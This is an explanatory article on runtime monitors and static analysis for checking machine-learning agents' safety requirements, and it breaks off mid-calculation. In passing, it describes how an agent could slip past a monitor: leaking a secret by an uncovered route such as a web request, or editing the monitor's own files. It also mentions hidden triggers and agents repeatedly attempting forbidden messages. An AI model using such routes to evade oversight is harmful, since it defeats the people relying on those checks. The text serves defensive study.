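# Runtime verification and static analysis for the safety of machine-learning systems: what observed evidence can settle and what needs code review

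## What is the difference between checking a run and checking the code?

Runtime verification and static analysis both check whether a computer system follows a stated rule. Runtime verification observes the system as it runs and compares its behaviour with the rule. Static analysis automatically examines code, configuration or other stored material without running the system in use. Engineers developed both methods for conventional software, such as the software in anti-skid brakes and power plants, where people wrote every instruction. In a machine-learning system, people write only some of the instructions, and training shapes the rest of the behaviour by adjusting numbers. Both methods still apply, but to different parts of the system and different kinds of claim.

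Let $P$ be the set of all runs that obey the rule. Runtime verification checks whether a single run $w$ is in $P$. A static method checks whether $\mathrm{Runs}(S) \subseteq P$, where $\mathrm{Runs}(S)$ is the set of all runs the system $S$ could produce. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) draws this distinction between runtime verification and model checking, a static technique that examines all the runs of a finite model of the system. Checking a single run often takes less computation, and an outsider can do it without a model of the system's internals, but a passing result applies only to that run.

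### Four things to inspect

Suppose a software company has built a coding agent by connecting a language model to tools that let it read files, run commands and send messages on a user's behalf. The company trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader (another program or model) scores them, and the training procedure shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well.

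Someone checking a claim about this agent can look in four places. The first is its traces, the records of what it did while working. The second is its weights, the numbers that training adjusted and that the model uses to compute each word it writes; a large model has billions of them. The third is the ordinary code and configuration around the model: the functions that carry out its commands, the permission files, the network settings, and the prompt, meaning the standing instructions the company puts before every task. The fourth is its training records, which may cover the data, the scores, what the grader received, and who approved each change.

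Anyone who knows the format of a permission file can find the line that forbids a command, but a model's weights contain no such line. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) points out that an agent's "program" is hard to pin down even outside the weights, because it is spread across prompts, tools, memories, policies and plans, and pieces that look harmless alone can fail together. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt tells an agent to issue refunds, but none of the agent's tools can show whether the customer has returned the item. The paper also notes that an agent may revise its own memory, instructions or generated code as it works. The version that runs may therefore differ from the one a reviewer approved.

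### Traces, monitors and verdicts

A trace is the recorded sequence of observable events in one run of a system. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, uses "event" for any observation about the system, and stresses that the choice of events determines which properties anyone can describe. For the coding agent, the events might be "opened file X", "ran command Y" and "sent message Z to address W".

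Collecting events from a running program requires machinery that the field calls instrumentation. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019), in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, compare the usual options. Existing logs need no special tools but may lack the detail needed to check the property. A tool can insert recording statements throughout the code, which captures almost anything but may interfere with the program. A wrapper around one library function, such as the one that sends messages, changes only a small part of the system but records only what passes through that function. Some execution environments also report events themselves, but only from a fixed set.

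The choice of which events to log, and in what order, can decide whether a run passes a check. Barke and Murali describe an email agent whose log records only reading and sending mail. The agent reads a message, leaks a password, then sends a proper reply. A check on that log finds nothing wrong because the leak isn't recorded. In their other example, no event is missing from the log. The rule is that an agent may not acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between, and a parent agent hands a resource it holds to a sub-agent. The same run obeys the rule if the log puts the parent's release before the sub-agent starts, but breaks it if the log puts the release after the sub-agent has finished.

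A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports or blocks violations of a stated property. It can work while the system runs or go through a stored log afterwards. Its output, called the verdict, is satisfied, violated or inconclusive. Suppose the rule is "no command before the user has logged in". The verdict is inconclusive at the start of the run, then changes to violated if a command comes first or to satisfied if the login comes first. Later events can't change either of those two verdicts.

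A monitor needs more verdicts than "yes" and "no", because with only those two it would have to report "yes" for a rule that the next event might break. Leucker and Schallhart say a good monitor must not commit to a verdict while some continuation of the run could still lead to a different one (impartiality), and must commit as soon as every continuation leads to the same one (anticipation).

Barke and Murali give an example of a monitor that blocks an agent's actions. A shop's agent looks up order 4821, and the monitor records that the customer has not yet shipped the item back. The agent checks the return policy, which is allowed, and then tries to refund 127. The monitor stops the call because its rule requires the return to arrive before any refund. The agent then makes a new plan and asks for confirmation of the return.

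Testing also involves checking runs, but a tester chooses inputs to try to cover the interesting cases, while a monitor checks runs on whatever inputs the system happens to receive. Leucker and Schallhart call runtime verification a form of passive testing, and "testing forever" when the monitor is built into the finished product.

The monitor is software too, so it can have bugs. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) presents a monitor for systems of several language-model agents, with a machine-checked proof that the monitor matches its specification. Most runtime-verification tools in use have no such proof, according to the paper. Even a perfect monitor can check only the execution it observes, not the system that produced it.

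### Checking without a run

Static analysis can check the same refund rule before the shop serves any customers. The analyser uses the tool descriptions and the workflow (the intended order of steps) to compute which situations the agent could get into. If some path leads to the refund step before the return has arrived, the analyser raises a warning. According to Barke and Murali, such a warning means that the configuration permits a bad execution, not that an execution has failed.

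A program may have infinitely many possible runs, so a static analyser can't always check each one. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that the analyser instead replaces the real set of runs with a larger, simpler set that a computer can represent. If the larger set contains no bad run, neither does the real one. Testing checks only a subset of the real runs, so it can miss a bad one outside that subset.

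In code review, a person or a model reads the code or configuration. Review does not guarantee coverage, because a tired reviewer can skip an important line. But a reviewer has some idea of what the code is for, and so may notice that the company wrote down the wrong rule, which an analyser that only enforces "no refund before the return arrives" cannot detect.

A process constraint is a rule about how people build or change a system, such as a required approval or a restricted data path. For example, a company might require a second engineer to approve any new tool before the agent can use it. This rule limits what can go into the agent but does not examine the agent itself, so a claim that relies on it needs evidence that people followed it.

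### False alarms, missed violations and soundness

Suppose the shop has twenty draft workflows for refunds, and three of them allow a refund too early. An analyser rejects those three and two good drafts. The last two rejections are false alarms. They might occur because the good drafts confirm the return by comparing two dates, while the analyser tracks only which steps have run, so its enlarged set of runs includes refunds that could never happen. If the analyser had passed one of the three bad drafts, that would have been a missed violation.

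An analysis is sound if it never approves a system that violates the property, though it may reject good ones. Catching three out of three is consistent with soundness but does not establish it, because the word covers every draft that anyone might ever submit. The opposite virtue, no false alarms, goes by the name of completeness, and Bertrand Meyer, in *Communications of the ACM*, suggests measuring how near a tool comes to it by its precision, the share of its rejections that are real violations. Here that is 3/5. (For most interesting properties of programs, theory rules out an analyser that is both sound and complete.)

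Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An analyser that rejects all twenty drafts is sound, but nobody would use it. Meyer grants that missing an error does more damage than raising a spurious warning, but he also reports the toolmakers' golden rule that "false alarms kill an analyzer". Users stop reading the warnings when most of them are irrelevant. He also cautions that "sound" can in practice mean "sound, except for the features that the tool does not handle yet", because toolmakers tend to cover a programming language step by step and leave the awkward features for later.

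Whether a checker is sound also depends on which property it is meant to enforce, so that property must be stated first. Suppose a bank declines a traveller's honest card purchase at a hotel abroad. This is a false alarm if the system is meant to stop fraud, but if the system is meant to let honest customers pay, it has failed to do what it is meant to do.

### What "safety property" means

In everyday speech a safe system is one that is unlikely to hurt anybody. The technical term is narrower in one way and much wider in another. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, start from the informal idea that a safety property forbids some "bad thing", and then require two things of it. The bad thing must happen at an identifiable point in the run, and it must be irremediable, so that no continuation of the run can satisfy the property afterwards. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*,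 gives the condition in a compact form. With $P$ again the set of acceptable runs, now taken as infinite sequences of events, $P$ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists k \;\; \forall \rho : \;\; \sigma[1..k]\cdot\rho \notin P$$

Here $\sigma$ is a run that breaks the rule, $\sigma[1..k]$ is its first $k$ events, and $\rho$ is any continuation. The formula means that every violation shows up in some finite part of a trace.

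The formula does not mention harm, so "the agent never writes the word *please*" is a safety property. "After an operator's order to stop, the agent eventually stops" matters a good deal to the operator, but it is a liveness property rather than a safety property. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens. No finite trace can refute it, because in this example the agent might still stop after the trace ends.

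"Irremediable" here means that nothing later in the run can change the fact that the rule was broken. If the rule says that the agent never writes to the backup folder, and the agent writes a file there and removes it a second later, it has still broken the rule, though it may have done no damage. Cousot uses "safety property" more narrowly, to mean that no possible execution reaches an erroneous state. Alpern and Schneider's definition also covers rules about the order of events, such as the refund rule, without recasting them as rules about states.

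An agent can satisfy every safety property its makers wrote down and still be unsafe in the ordinary sense. The email agent with the leaked password is an example.

### The coding agent's nine requirements

The company that runs the coding agent wants to be able to claim the following.

1. The agent sends no message to the outside after it has read a secret file.
2. The agent eventually answers every request.
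3. The agent deletes nothing without the user's consent.
4. The agent's command-risk classifier, a small neural network that labels each command harmless or risky, keeps its label when the input changes slightly.
5. Text from the web cannot choose who receives a message.
6. The agent's answers to one customer do not depend on another customer's private record.
7. The agent fails less than once in a million tasks and has no hidden trigger, meaning no special input that switches it to some other behaviour.
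8. During training the grader never saw the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer.
9. The agent's sandbox, the closed-off environment in which its commands run, has no route to the internet.

Requirement 1 forbids every outside message after the agent reads the secret file, even one unrelated to the file. A similar rule in Barke and Murali's collection of agent specifications forbids only messages whose content derives from a confidential source, so checking it requires different evidence. Requirement 5 is also narrow. It lets the agent read web pages and quote them in a message, but a page must not determine the address the message is sent to.

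Suppose an auditor receives the agent's complete, timestamped logs for the past year, covering every file it opened, command it ran, page it fetched and message it sent or received. She has no access to the weights, the code or the training records. Which of the nine requirements could she check? Readers may want to guess for each one before continuing, and to note whether the logs could show that the agent met the requirement or only that it did not.

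## What can each kind of check decide in principle?

The wording of a requirement limits what any trace could reveal about it, so the auditor can work out part of her answer before she opens a log. Requirement 1 (no outside message after the agent has read a secret file) and requirement 2 (an answer, eventually, to every request) are both one-line rules about the order of events. But a log could contain proof that the agent broke requirement 1, while no log of any length could do so for requirement 2.

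### Why halting a run enforces only safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a mechanism can enforce by only observing a system's steps and halting the system when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most of the protection inside operating systems work this way. Such a mechanism has information only about the steps so far, not about future steps or other runs the system might have had. Compilers and theorem provers work differently, because they analyze the program's text and draw conclusions about all its runs.

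Schneider derives three conditions from this description. Let $P$ again be the set of acceptable runs, now including finite runs as well as infinite ones, because a halted system produces a finite run.

The mechanism observes one run, so the rule has to judge each run by itself. A system $S$ obeys such a rule exactly when

$$\forall \sigma \in \mathrm{Runs}(S):\;\; \sigma \in P$$

Some security rules already fail here, such as those about information flow, which depend on how a run compares with other possible runs.

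The mechanism also can't count on later steps to repair a run. Suppose a finite run $\tau$ is unacceptable, but some longer run that begins with $\tau$ would be fine. The system might stop right after $\tau$, and then an unacceptable run has happened. So the mechanism must prevent $\tau$, and by doing so it prevents the longer run too. For any rule it enforces, then, an unacceptable beginning must spoil every continuation $\rho$:

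$$\forall \text{ finite } \tau \notin P \;\; \forall \rho:\;\; \tau\cdot\rho \notin P$$

Finally, the mechanism has to reject a bad run at some definite moment, after finitely many steps:

$$\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists k:\;\; \sigma[1..k] \notin P$$

Every unacceptable run $\sigma$ has an unacceptable finite beginning, because rejection comes after finitely many steps. No continuation of that beginning is acceptable, because later steps cannot undo a violation. A rule that meets these two conditions is by definition a safety property, so mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

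According to the theorem, every rule that such a mechanism can enforce is a safety property, but it cannot enforce some safety properties, such as deadlines.

Schneider also points out that a mechanism that enforces a stricter rule also enforces every looser rule that follows from it. However, it halts runs the looser rule would have allowed, and in the extreme case it halts every run. Requirement 1 seems to make this trade-off, since a monitor can enforce it but it blocks harmless messages along with leaks.

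### Running the automaton for requirement 1

Schneider writes such rules as security automata, which have a set of states and, for each state, a list of the permitted steps and the state each step leads to. His first example forbids "Send" after "FileRead", which is requirement 1 almost word for word. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read". In "no file read", the automaton permits every step, and a FileRead leads to "file read". In "file read", it permits every step except a Send, and no step leads back to "no file read".

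Before each step, the monitor looks for a matching transition and halts the system if it finds none. Suppose a user asks the coding agent to help an outside contractor with a failing program, and that "FileRead" means reading a secret file.

| Step the agent is about to take | State before the step | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Send the contractor a greeting | no file read | permits it |
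| Read the file of passwords | no file read | permits it and moves to "file read" |
| Run the tests | file read | permits it |
| Send the contractor the test results | file read | finds no transition and halts the agent |

This monitor needs one bit of memory, but monitors for other safety properties need more. Schneider's example is a rule that some variable must equal, at every step, the sum of all its earlier values. A monitor for this rule needs storage that grows without limit. He thought that real security policies do not require this. However, *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Rosu, 2012) shows that, in theory, monitoring a safety property can be arbitrarily hard. It also shows that there are as many safety properties as real numbers, so no formal language can express them all.

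The automaton's main weakness is its definition of "Send". According to Schneider, there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and whoever writes the rule must find them all. The coding agent might email the contractor, push a file to a public code repository, or request a web page whose address contains the password. If the definition omits the web request, the automaton stays in "file read" while the agent leaks the password. The monitor must also be able to stop the agent, and the agent must be unable to alter the monitor's state. That last condition fails if the agent can edit any file on its machine, including the monitor's.

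The auditor can run the same automaton over last year's log. Since her log is complete, she will find every violation of requirement 1 in it.

### Requirement 2 and the missing deadline

Requirement 2 is a liveness property, so a request from March that is still unanswered when the log ends on 31 December does not break it. Append an answer to each open request, let no further requests arrive, and any finite trace becomes an acceptable run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, put the definition of liveness into symbols:

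$$\forall \text{ finite } \tau \;\; \exists \rho:\;\; \tau\cdot\rho \in P$$

Schneider's example from electronic commerce has the same limitation. His automaton monitors a service provider and, once a customer has paid, permits no step except delivering the service. The provider can still stop and do nothing, and no automaton of this kind can force it to deliver.

The usual fix is to add a deadline. "The agent answers every request within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a violation is a request left open for more than ten minutes, and the auditor can check for that using only the timestamps. This requirement is stricter than requirement 2. An agent that always meets the deadline also satisfies requirement 2, but so does an agent that answers every request after eleven minutes and misses the deadline every time. A missed deadline therefore doesn't show whether requirement 2 holds.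 Somebody also has to choose the length of the deadline, and the original requirement gives no basis for that choice.

### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

The deadline makes the requirement checkable, but a monitor still can't enforce it. Halting the agent in the tenth minute produces no answer and doesn't stop the clock. Schneider observes that the same rule becomes enforceable if it counts the system's own steps instead of seconds, because a halted system takes no more steps. (This is little comfort to the user, who still has no answer.)

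Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made the difference precise by sorting events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. A tick of the clock belongs to the observable sort. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody logs in for at least three time units.
- After a request, a delivery follows within three time units, unless the system stops in the meantime.

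Both rules are safety properties. A monitor can enforce the login rule without controlling the failure or the clock, because only a login can break the rule and the monitor can block logins. It can't enforce the delivery rule, because a clock tick breaks that rule and the monitor can't block ticks. After a request and three ticks, the run is still acceptable, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene before the fourth tick breaks the rule.

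Basin and colleagues use this to derive conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, whereas Schneider's are only necessary. A monitor can enforce a rule exactly when the empty run is acceptable, an algorithm can tell which finite traces are beginnings of acceptable runs, and every violating run has a beginning that already breaks the rule and ends with an event the monitor can prevent. An algorithm can determine in advance whether a monitor could enforce a rule given as a finite-state automaton, but no algorithm can do this in general for automata that also have an unlimited stack as memory.

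The coding agent's monitor can't prevent many of the events that affect the agent, such as users sending requests, web pages changing, and administrators withdrawing permissions. It therefore can't enforce the rule "the agent has no open session on a server once an administrator has withdrawn its access". If a session is open when the administrator withdraws access, the withdrawal breaks the rule before the monitor can act. The monitor can enforce the rule "the agent opens no new session after the withdrawal", because it can block attempts to open one.

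### Verdicts that stay inconclusive

A rule like requirement 2 is about runs that may go on forever, and a monitor only ever has a finite piece. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this mismatch by giving the three verdicts an exact meaning, and they describe how to build a monitor automatically from a rule written in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for rules about the order of events. With $P$ once more a set of infinite runs and $u$ the trace so far, the verdict is

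$$V(u) = \begin{cases} \text{satisfied} & \text{if } u\cdot\rho \in P \text{ for every infinite } \rho \\ \text{violated} & \text{if } u\cdot\rho \notin P \text{ for every infinite } \rho \\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The verdict for requirement 2 is never "violated", because the agent can always catch up later, and never "satisfied", because a new request may still arrive that the agent ignores forever. Even a perfect monitor would therefore return "inconclusive" after every finite trace.

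Observation can settle some liveness properties, so liveness alone does not explain this. The verdict on "the agent eventually writes an audit record" turns to "satisfied" as soon as the record appears. The verdict on requirement 1 can turn to "violated" but never to "satisfied", because the agent could always read a secret file later and then send a message. If the auditor finds no violation in her log, she has shown that last year's events contain none, but the verdict on requirement 1 is inconclusive if the agent is still running.

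Pnueli and Zaks call a property monitorable if every finite trace has some finite extension that produces a definite verdict. Requirement 1 and the audit rule are monitorable, but requirement 2 is not. Some non-monitorable properties can still produce a verdict on some traces. One example is "the agent's first action is a login, and it eventually answers every request". The monitor can report a violation immediately if the first action is not a login, but after a login no later event can produce a verdict, so further monitoring is useless.

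*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) reports that a wide range of formulas in linear temporal logic are not monitorable under the three-valued approach. It proposes a semantics that distinguishes degrees of violation, so that a monitor can report more than a single undecided verdict.

Researchers define "monitorable" differently. Under Rosu's notion of a monitor, the monitorable properties are exactly the safety properties, so the audit rule is not monitorable in his sense, although it is in Pnueli and Zaks's.

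### What a monitor gains by editing actions

Schneider's mechanism can only respond by halting the system. The refund monitor described earlier refused one call and let the agent make a new plan, but Schneider argues that this kind of response does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. A monitor can enforce more rules when it can hold actions back and release them later.

Ligatti and colleagues use the term "edit automaton" for a monitor that can suppress an action while the program carries on as if the action had happened, and can insert actions of its own. Such a monitor can enforce a liveness property such as the rule that an agent which does anything must eventually write an audit record. It holds back every action until the agent writes the record, then releases the whole batch. If the agent never writes the record, nothing reaches the outside world, which satisfies the rule because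 a run with no actions is acceptable.

The technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, in which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are:

$$\forall \text{ infinite } \sigma:\;\; \sigma \in P \iff \{k : \sigma[1..k] \in P\} \text{ is infinite}$$

Every safety property has this form, and so do some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. The edit automaton releases its batch each time the run reaches an acceptable point. (The rule must also allow the empty run, and an algorithm must be able to judge finite runs.)

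A monitor still cannot enforce Requirement 2. Suppose an agent accepts a second request before it answers the first, a third before it answers the second, and so on without end. It answers every request, so the run is acceptable, but after the first request arrives, at least one request is always open. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about programs that open and close shared resources. A monitor could insert a stock reply after each request, but their definition of enforcement also requires the monitor to leave acceptable runs unchanged, and stock replies would change runs in which the agent was about to answer properly.

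Holding actions back has practical limits too. A monitor can't hold back an email and report it as sent if the program needs the reply before it can continue. For the coding agent, a monitor could delay changes to a local copy of the code, but not a question to a colleague.

### Static analysis against monitoring

Static analysis is limited by what can be computed. The arguments about finite traces don't limit it, because it doesn't depend on any particular run. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares what static analysis and runtime verification can enforce, using one mathematical model for both. In this model, a program is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The program works in private memory and leaves a trace of observable events, and the checker learns each input only when the program reads it.

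A static analysis has to accept or reject every program in finite time, before the program runs. The rules it can enforce exactly are therefore the decidable ones, meaning those for which some algorithm always finishes with the correct yes or no. For example, an analyser can determine whether a program always halts within 100 steps by simulating it on every input of up to 100 symbols, because the program can't read more than that in 100 steps. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it eventually halts. An analyser can still avoid accepting any program that runs forever by accepting only those that halt within 100 steps, but it then also rejects programs that halt on step 101.

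The corresponding class for monitors is the co-recursively enumerable properties. A rule is in this class if some procedure rejects every violating program after a finite time, though the procedure may run forever on a program that obeys the rule. Any rule that a monitor enforces is in the class, because a procedure can apply the monitor's test for finite traces to every finite beginning of every run the program could have. If the program can break the rule, this search eventually reaches a beginning that fails the test; otherwise it never ends. The argument assumes that a computer can carry out the monitor's test on any finite trace, a condition that Schneider left implicit and that Hamlen and colleagues credit to Viswanathan.

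Their example of a rule that a monitor can enforce but static analysis can't is that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk from which a computer starts up. Predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever do so is as hard as the halting problem. A monitor doesn't have to predict this, because it can prevent the write when the program is about to make it. The same problem arises whenever the coding agent writes a script. No analyser can determine for every script whether it would ever open an outside connection, but a monitor can let the script run and block any such connection.

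In the model of Hamlen and colleagues, a monitor that has the program's text can enforce everything a static analysis can, and more. The first event of every run contains the program's full text, so the monitor can run the static analysis before the program does anything else and halt the program if the analysis rejects it.

Hamlen and colleagues give several reasons why static analysis isn't redundant. It reports a problem before the program runs, whereas a monitor may report it arbitrarily late, and only on some runs. By then the program may have done part of its work, which somebody has to undo. Khan, in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, stresses that the effects of an agent's tools are often irreversible, as with a sent email or a payment, so database rollback methods don't carry over.

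Another reason is that a static check adds nothing to the program's running time, while a monitor usually slows it down. Khan measured the overhead of run-time safeguards that keep several language-model agents from acting on out-of-date shared data. On one workload, a method called snapshot isolation added about 8% to the text that the models processed. Locking the data for the length of each operation raised the cost by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude.

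The inclusion also depends on both checkers having the same information, which they often don't. If the analyser works from the source code and the monitor has only the compiled program, which lacks some of that information, each may be able to enforce rules that the other can't. A firewall that inspects the coding agent's network traffic has no access to the agent's prompt or permission file.

Even with full information, monitors can't enforce every rule in the co-recursively enumerable class. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to a program and can't take it back. When the program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The rule is that a program never uses the resource after making this announcement. A monitor can detect a later use, but by then two programs may hold the resource at once. To prevent that, the monitor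 would have to block the announcement, which requires predicting what the program will do next. A monitor that can only halt programs also can't enforce the rule "this program never halts". Hamlen and colleagues therefore treat the class as an upper bound on what monitors can enforce, and get a closer match by also requiring that some method of rewriting the program could enforce the rule.

These results concern a single checker that must give the right answer for every program. They don't make any particular program unprovable, and a twenty-line script may be easy to prove harmless. In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also delivers a proof, and the recipient only has to check it, which is a mechanical task that always finishes. Some rules that no algorithm can decide from code alone become decidable for pairs of code and proof.

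### Missing events and unanswerable questions

A check may fail because it has no access to the events that matter, or because it has the information but can't compute the answer. Hamlen and colleagues complain that people often conflate these two causes, which need largely different remedies.

The email agent's log was missing the events that would have shown the password leak. A faster computer or a more sophisticated monitor could not have detected the leak from that log, so the remedy is to record more events.

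When the coding agent writes a script, the monitor may have every line of it and still be unable to predict whether the script will ever open a connection. Recording more events would not help it predict this. A different mechanism might work, such as blocking the connection when the script attempts it, and so might a coarser rule, such as permitting only scripts that contain no network commands and can't start other programs.

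A monitor may be unable to enforce requirement 2 because it lacks information or because the necessary test cannot be computed, depending on what it has access to. With only a trace, it cannot reject an agent that will never answer, because the trace does not include future events. Given the complete program and unlimited computing power, it could reject at the first event any program capable of ignoring a request forever. Hamlen and colleagues make this point about the rule that a program must eventually halt. That rule meets all three of Schneider's conditions if the monitor may consult the program's text, but it is still unenforceable because no computer can carry out the test.

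### Stopping a bad run and showing that there are none

When a monitor keeps a program out of the boot sector, nobody learns whether the program would ever have written there. The monitor guarantees something about the program and the monitor together. If $S$ is the agent and $S_M$ is the agent with a monitor attached, the guarantee is

$$\mathrm{Runs}(S_M) \subseteq P \qquad \text{and not} \qquad \mathrm{Runs}(S) \subseteq P$$

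If the monitor for requirement 1 worked all year and never had to halt the coding agent, then the agent never attempted a forbidden message on the tasks it received, though it might on other tasks. If the monitor instead halted the agent forty times, the company can still say that the deployed product met requirement 1, because no forbidden message got out. But the company has also learned that its agent tries to send such messages, which should matter to a customer who runs the same agent without the monitor.

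The claim that the monitored product can't let a forbidden message out next year depends on whether the definition of "Send" covers every route and whether the agent can tamper with the monitor. The monitor's log can't show whether every route is covered, because a message sent by an uncovered route leaves no event in it, so someone has to read the code and the configuration.

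## How well do runtime monitors work when they must judge meaning?

Requirement 3 (the coding agent deletes nothing without the user's consent) is no harder than requirement 1 when written as a rule about order. A deletion may only come after a consent, and a two-state automaton can track that. But the automaton takes as input whether each step was a deletion and whether it was a consent. If the agent deletes files by calling a tool named "delete", the log contains that name, and a string comparison is enough to detect the deletion. Consent has no such label in the log, only a user message such as "clear out the old test files, but check with me if you're unsure", and someone has to decide whether those words cover the folder the agent is about to remove.

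In ordinary software, a fixed procedure decides each test on a single event. Barke and Murali note that for agents, a fallible model may decide it, for example when a cooking agent has a rule about rotten food. Developers can evaluate such a condition on the trace by prompting a language model or by running a short program that a model has written. The program is easier to review, but it still relies on a model's interpretation of the words, which may be wrong.

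Sometimes a company can change the interface so that nobody has to guess whether the user consented. One rule in Barke and Murali's collection requires a single-use confirmation token that matches the token from an earlier confirmation request. If the delete tool requires such a token, consent becomes an event in the log like any other. But every deletion then interrupts the user, and the log still shows only that they pressed a button, not that they knew what was in the folder.

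### From a rule to a blocked deletion

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules about agents, along with software that enforces the rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a list of checks (conditions that must all hold) and an enforcement (what happens if they do). In the paper's introductory example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user.

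A rule for requirement 3 could use three parts that AgentSpec already has. The trigger is that the agent is about to run Python code, the check is a function named `is_destructive_cmd`, and the enforcement is again to ask the user. Suppose the user wants more disk space and the model proposes a program that contains the deletion command `rm`. AgentSpec works inside LangChain, a common framework for building agents, and intercepts the function that moves the agent from one step to the next, so it can call `is_destructive_cmd` before the program runs. That function searches the program's text for commands such as `rm` and returns "true". The user sees the proposed step and either permits it or ends the task.

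Other rules can stop the agent, run a predefined action, or show the model which rule it was about to break so it can plan a different step.

Under this rule, the software asks the user for a fresh answer instead of testing whether they consented earlier, and the user is the best judge of that question. The software then only has to recognise deletions, but this is difficult, as it was with "Send", because Python has many ways to delete a file.

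### What the evaluations measured

Wang and colleagues tested their rules for code on RedCode-Exec, which has 750 instructions to do something risky, 30 in each of 25 categories. They wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, then inspected the flagged programs themselves and let the harmless ones run. The results below are totals across the categories.

| | Programs |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to run | 422 |
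| The rules flagged | 333 |
| The researchers judged harmless after a flag | 58 |

By Meyer's measure, the precision is 275/333, or 83%. Of the 89 programs that the rules let through, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had left out the bug it was told to write. Without those 58, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which agrees with the paper's headline of "over 90%". Of the other 31 programs let through, 22 were in the side-channel category. Such programs reveal a secret indirectly, for instance through the time they take to answer, and no single command marks them as dangerous.

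The category closest to requirement 3 is "delete sensitive files". The agent refused all thirty instructions in that category, so the experiment produced no data on how well a deletion rule works.

A second experiment used an agent that controls a household robotic arm. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With them, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. These rules required little judgement. For example, the pouring rule stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. That rule alone prevented 96 of the risky cases.

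The results were weaker when OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules. On code, its rules caught 87% of the risky cases it had not seen as examples. Some rules protected only the configuration files named in the examples. For the household agent, one rule failed to flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe, and when given a vague instruction about dangerous pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring.

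The checks took 2.8 milliseconds on average, for an agent whose runs took 25 seconds. That figure is for Python functions that inspect text. When a rule requires an answer from the user or a language model, the delay lasts until the answer arrives.

In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) let the model propose actions on cloud servers but never run them directly. The model submits a structured request with a justification. Separate software compares the request with written policies and the true state of the servers, then checks that it is consistent with the justification and the information the model had. In the prototype, the policies blocked 93% of the unsafe requests and the consistency check rejected the other 7%, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. So on this benchmark, explicit rules and accurate facts were enough to stop most unsafe requests. The consistency check probably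 helps least with honest mistakes, because a model that takes the live database for a test copy can give a consistent reason for deleting it.

Perfect scores are not rare in this field. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 100% conformance for its system, Agent-C, on retail and airline agents. But conformance scores only measure whether an agent follows the rules as someone encoded them, and the benchmark may not contain cases where the encoded rules differ from what was intended.

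*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that many benchmarks lack the information needed to test whether a monitor judges meaning correctly. The study ran temporal monitors over recorded attacks from two agent-security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. The recordings largely lacked approvals, timestamps and changes of state, so the temporal rules depended mostly on each step's action type, and keyword rules would have produced the same verdicts. On traces like these, a monitor that correctly recognises consent gets the same score as one that blocks every deletion.

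### Rules over a whole conversation

A monitor for consent has to follow the conversation as well as the tool calls. Cohen and colleagues built TemporalGuard for rules about conversations. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it as a past-time temporal logic, meaning its rules refer only to the present and the past. An example is "If the assistant gives out account details, the user has already passed an identity check." Such a rule doesn't depend on later events, so a monitor can give a definite yes or no at every turn, without the open-ended waiting that requirement 2 involves.

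Requirement 3 can be written in the same way. Let $c_t$ be true if the user consents to deletions at step $t$, let $w_t$ be true if the user withdraws consent, and let $C_t$ be true while consent is in force. Then

$$C_t = c_t \lor (C_{t-1} \land \lnot w_t)$$

and a deletion at step $t$ breaks the rule exactly when $C_t$ is false. (A real rule would keep a separate $C_t$ for each file or folder.)

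Another option is to give a language model the whole transcript and ask whether the agent ever deleted anything without consent. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested such judges on artificial traces and found that they became less reliable as the relevant events moved further apart or as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20. Small models that only labelled individual steps, with temporal logic to combine the labels, did as well as the strongest models judging whole traces, or better. It therefore seems sensible to ask a model only whether each message gives consent, and to use a temporal logic formula to combine the answers.

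This division also shows which part of the verdict an outsider can check. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, count a technique as formal only if a second, independent tool could check its output. Anyone given the labels can recompute $C_t$ and confirm the verdict. The labels themselves can't be confirmed this way, because the formula handles a wrong $c_t$ the same way as a correct one.

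### How a 2% error spreads over 200 steps

Suppose the test for consent is wrong 2% of the time, whatever the true answer, and the monitor applies it at each of 200 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{200} \approx 0.982$$

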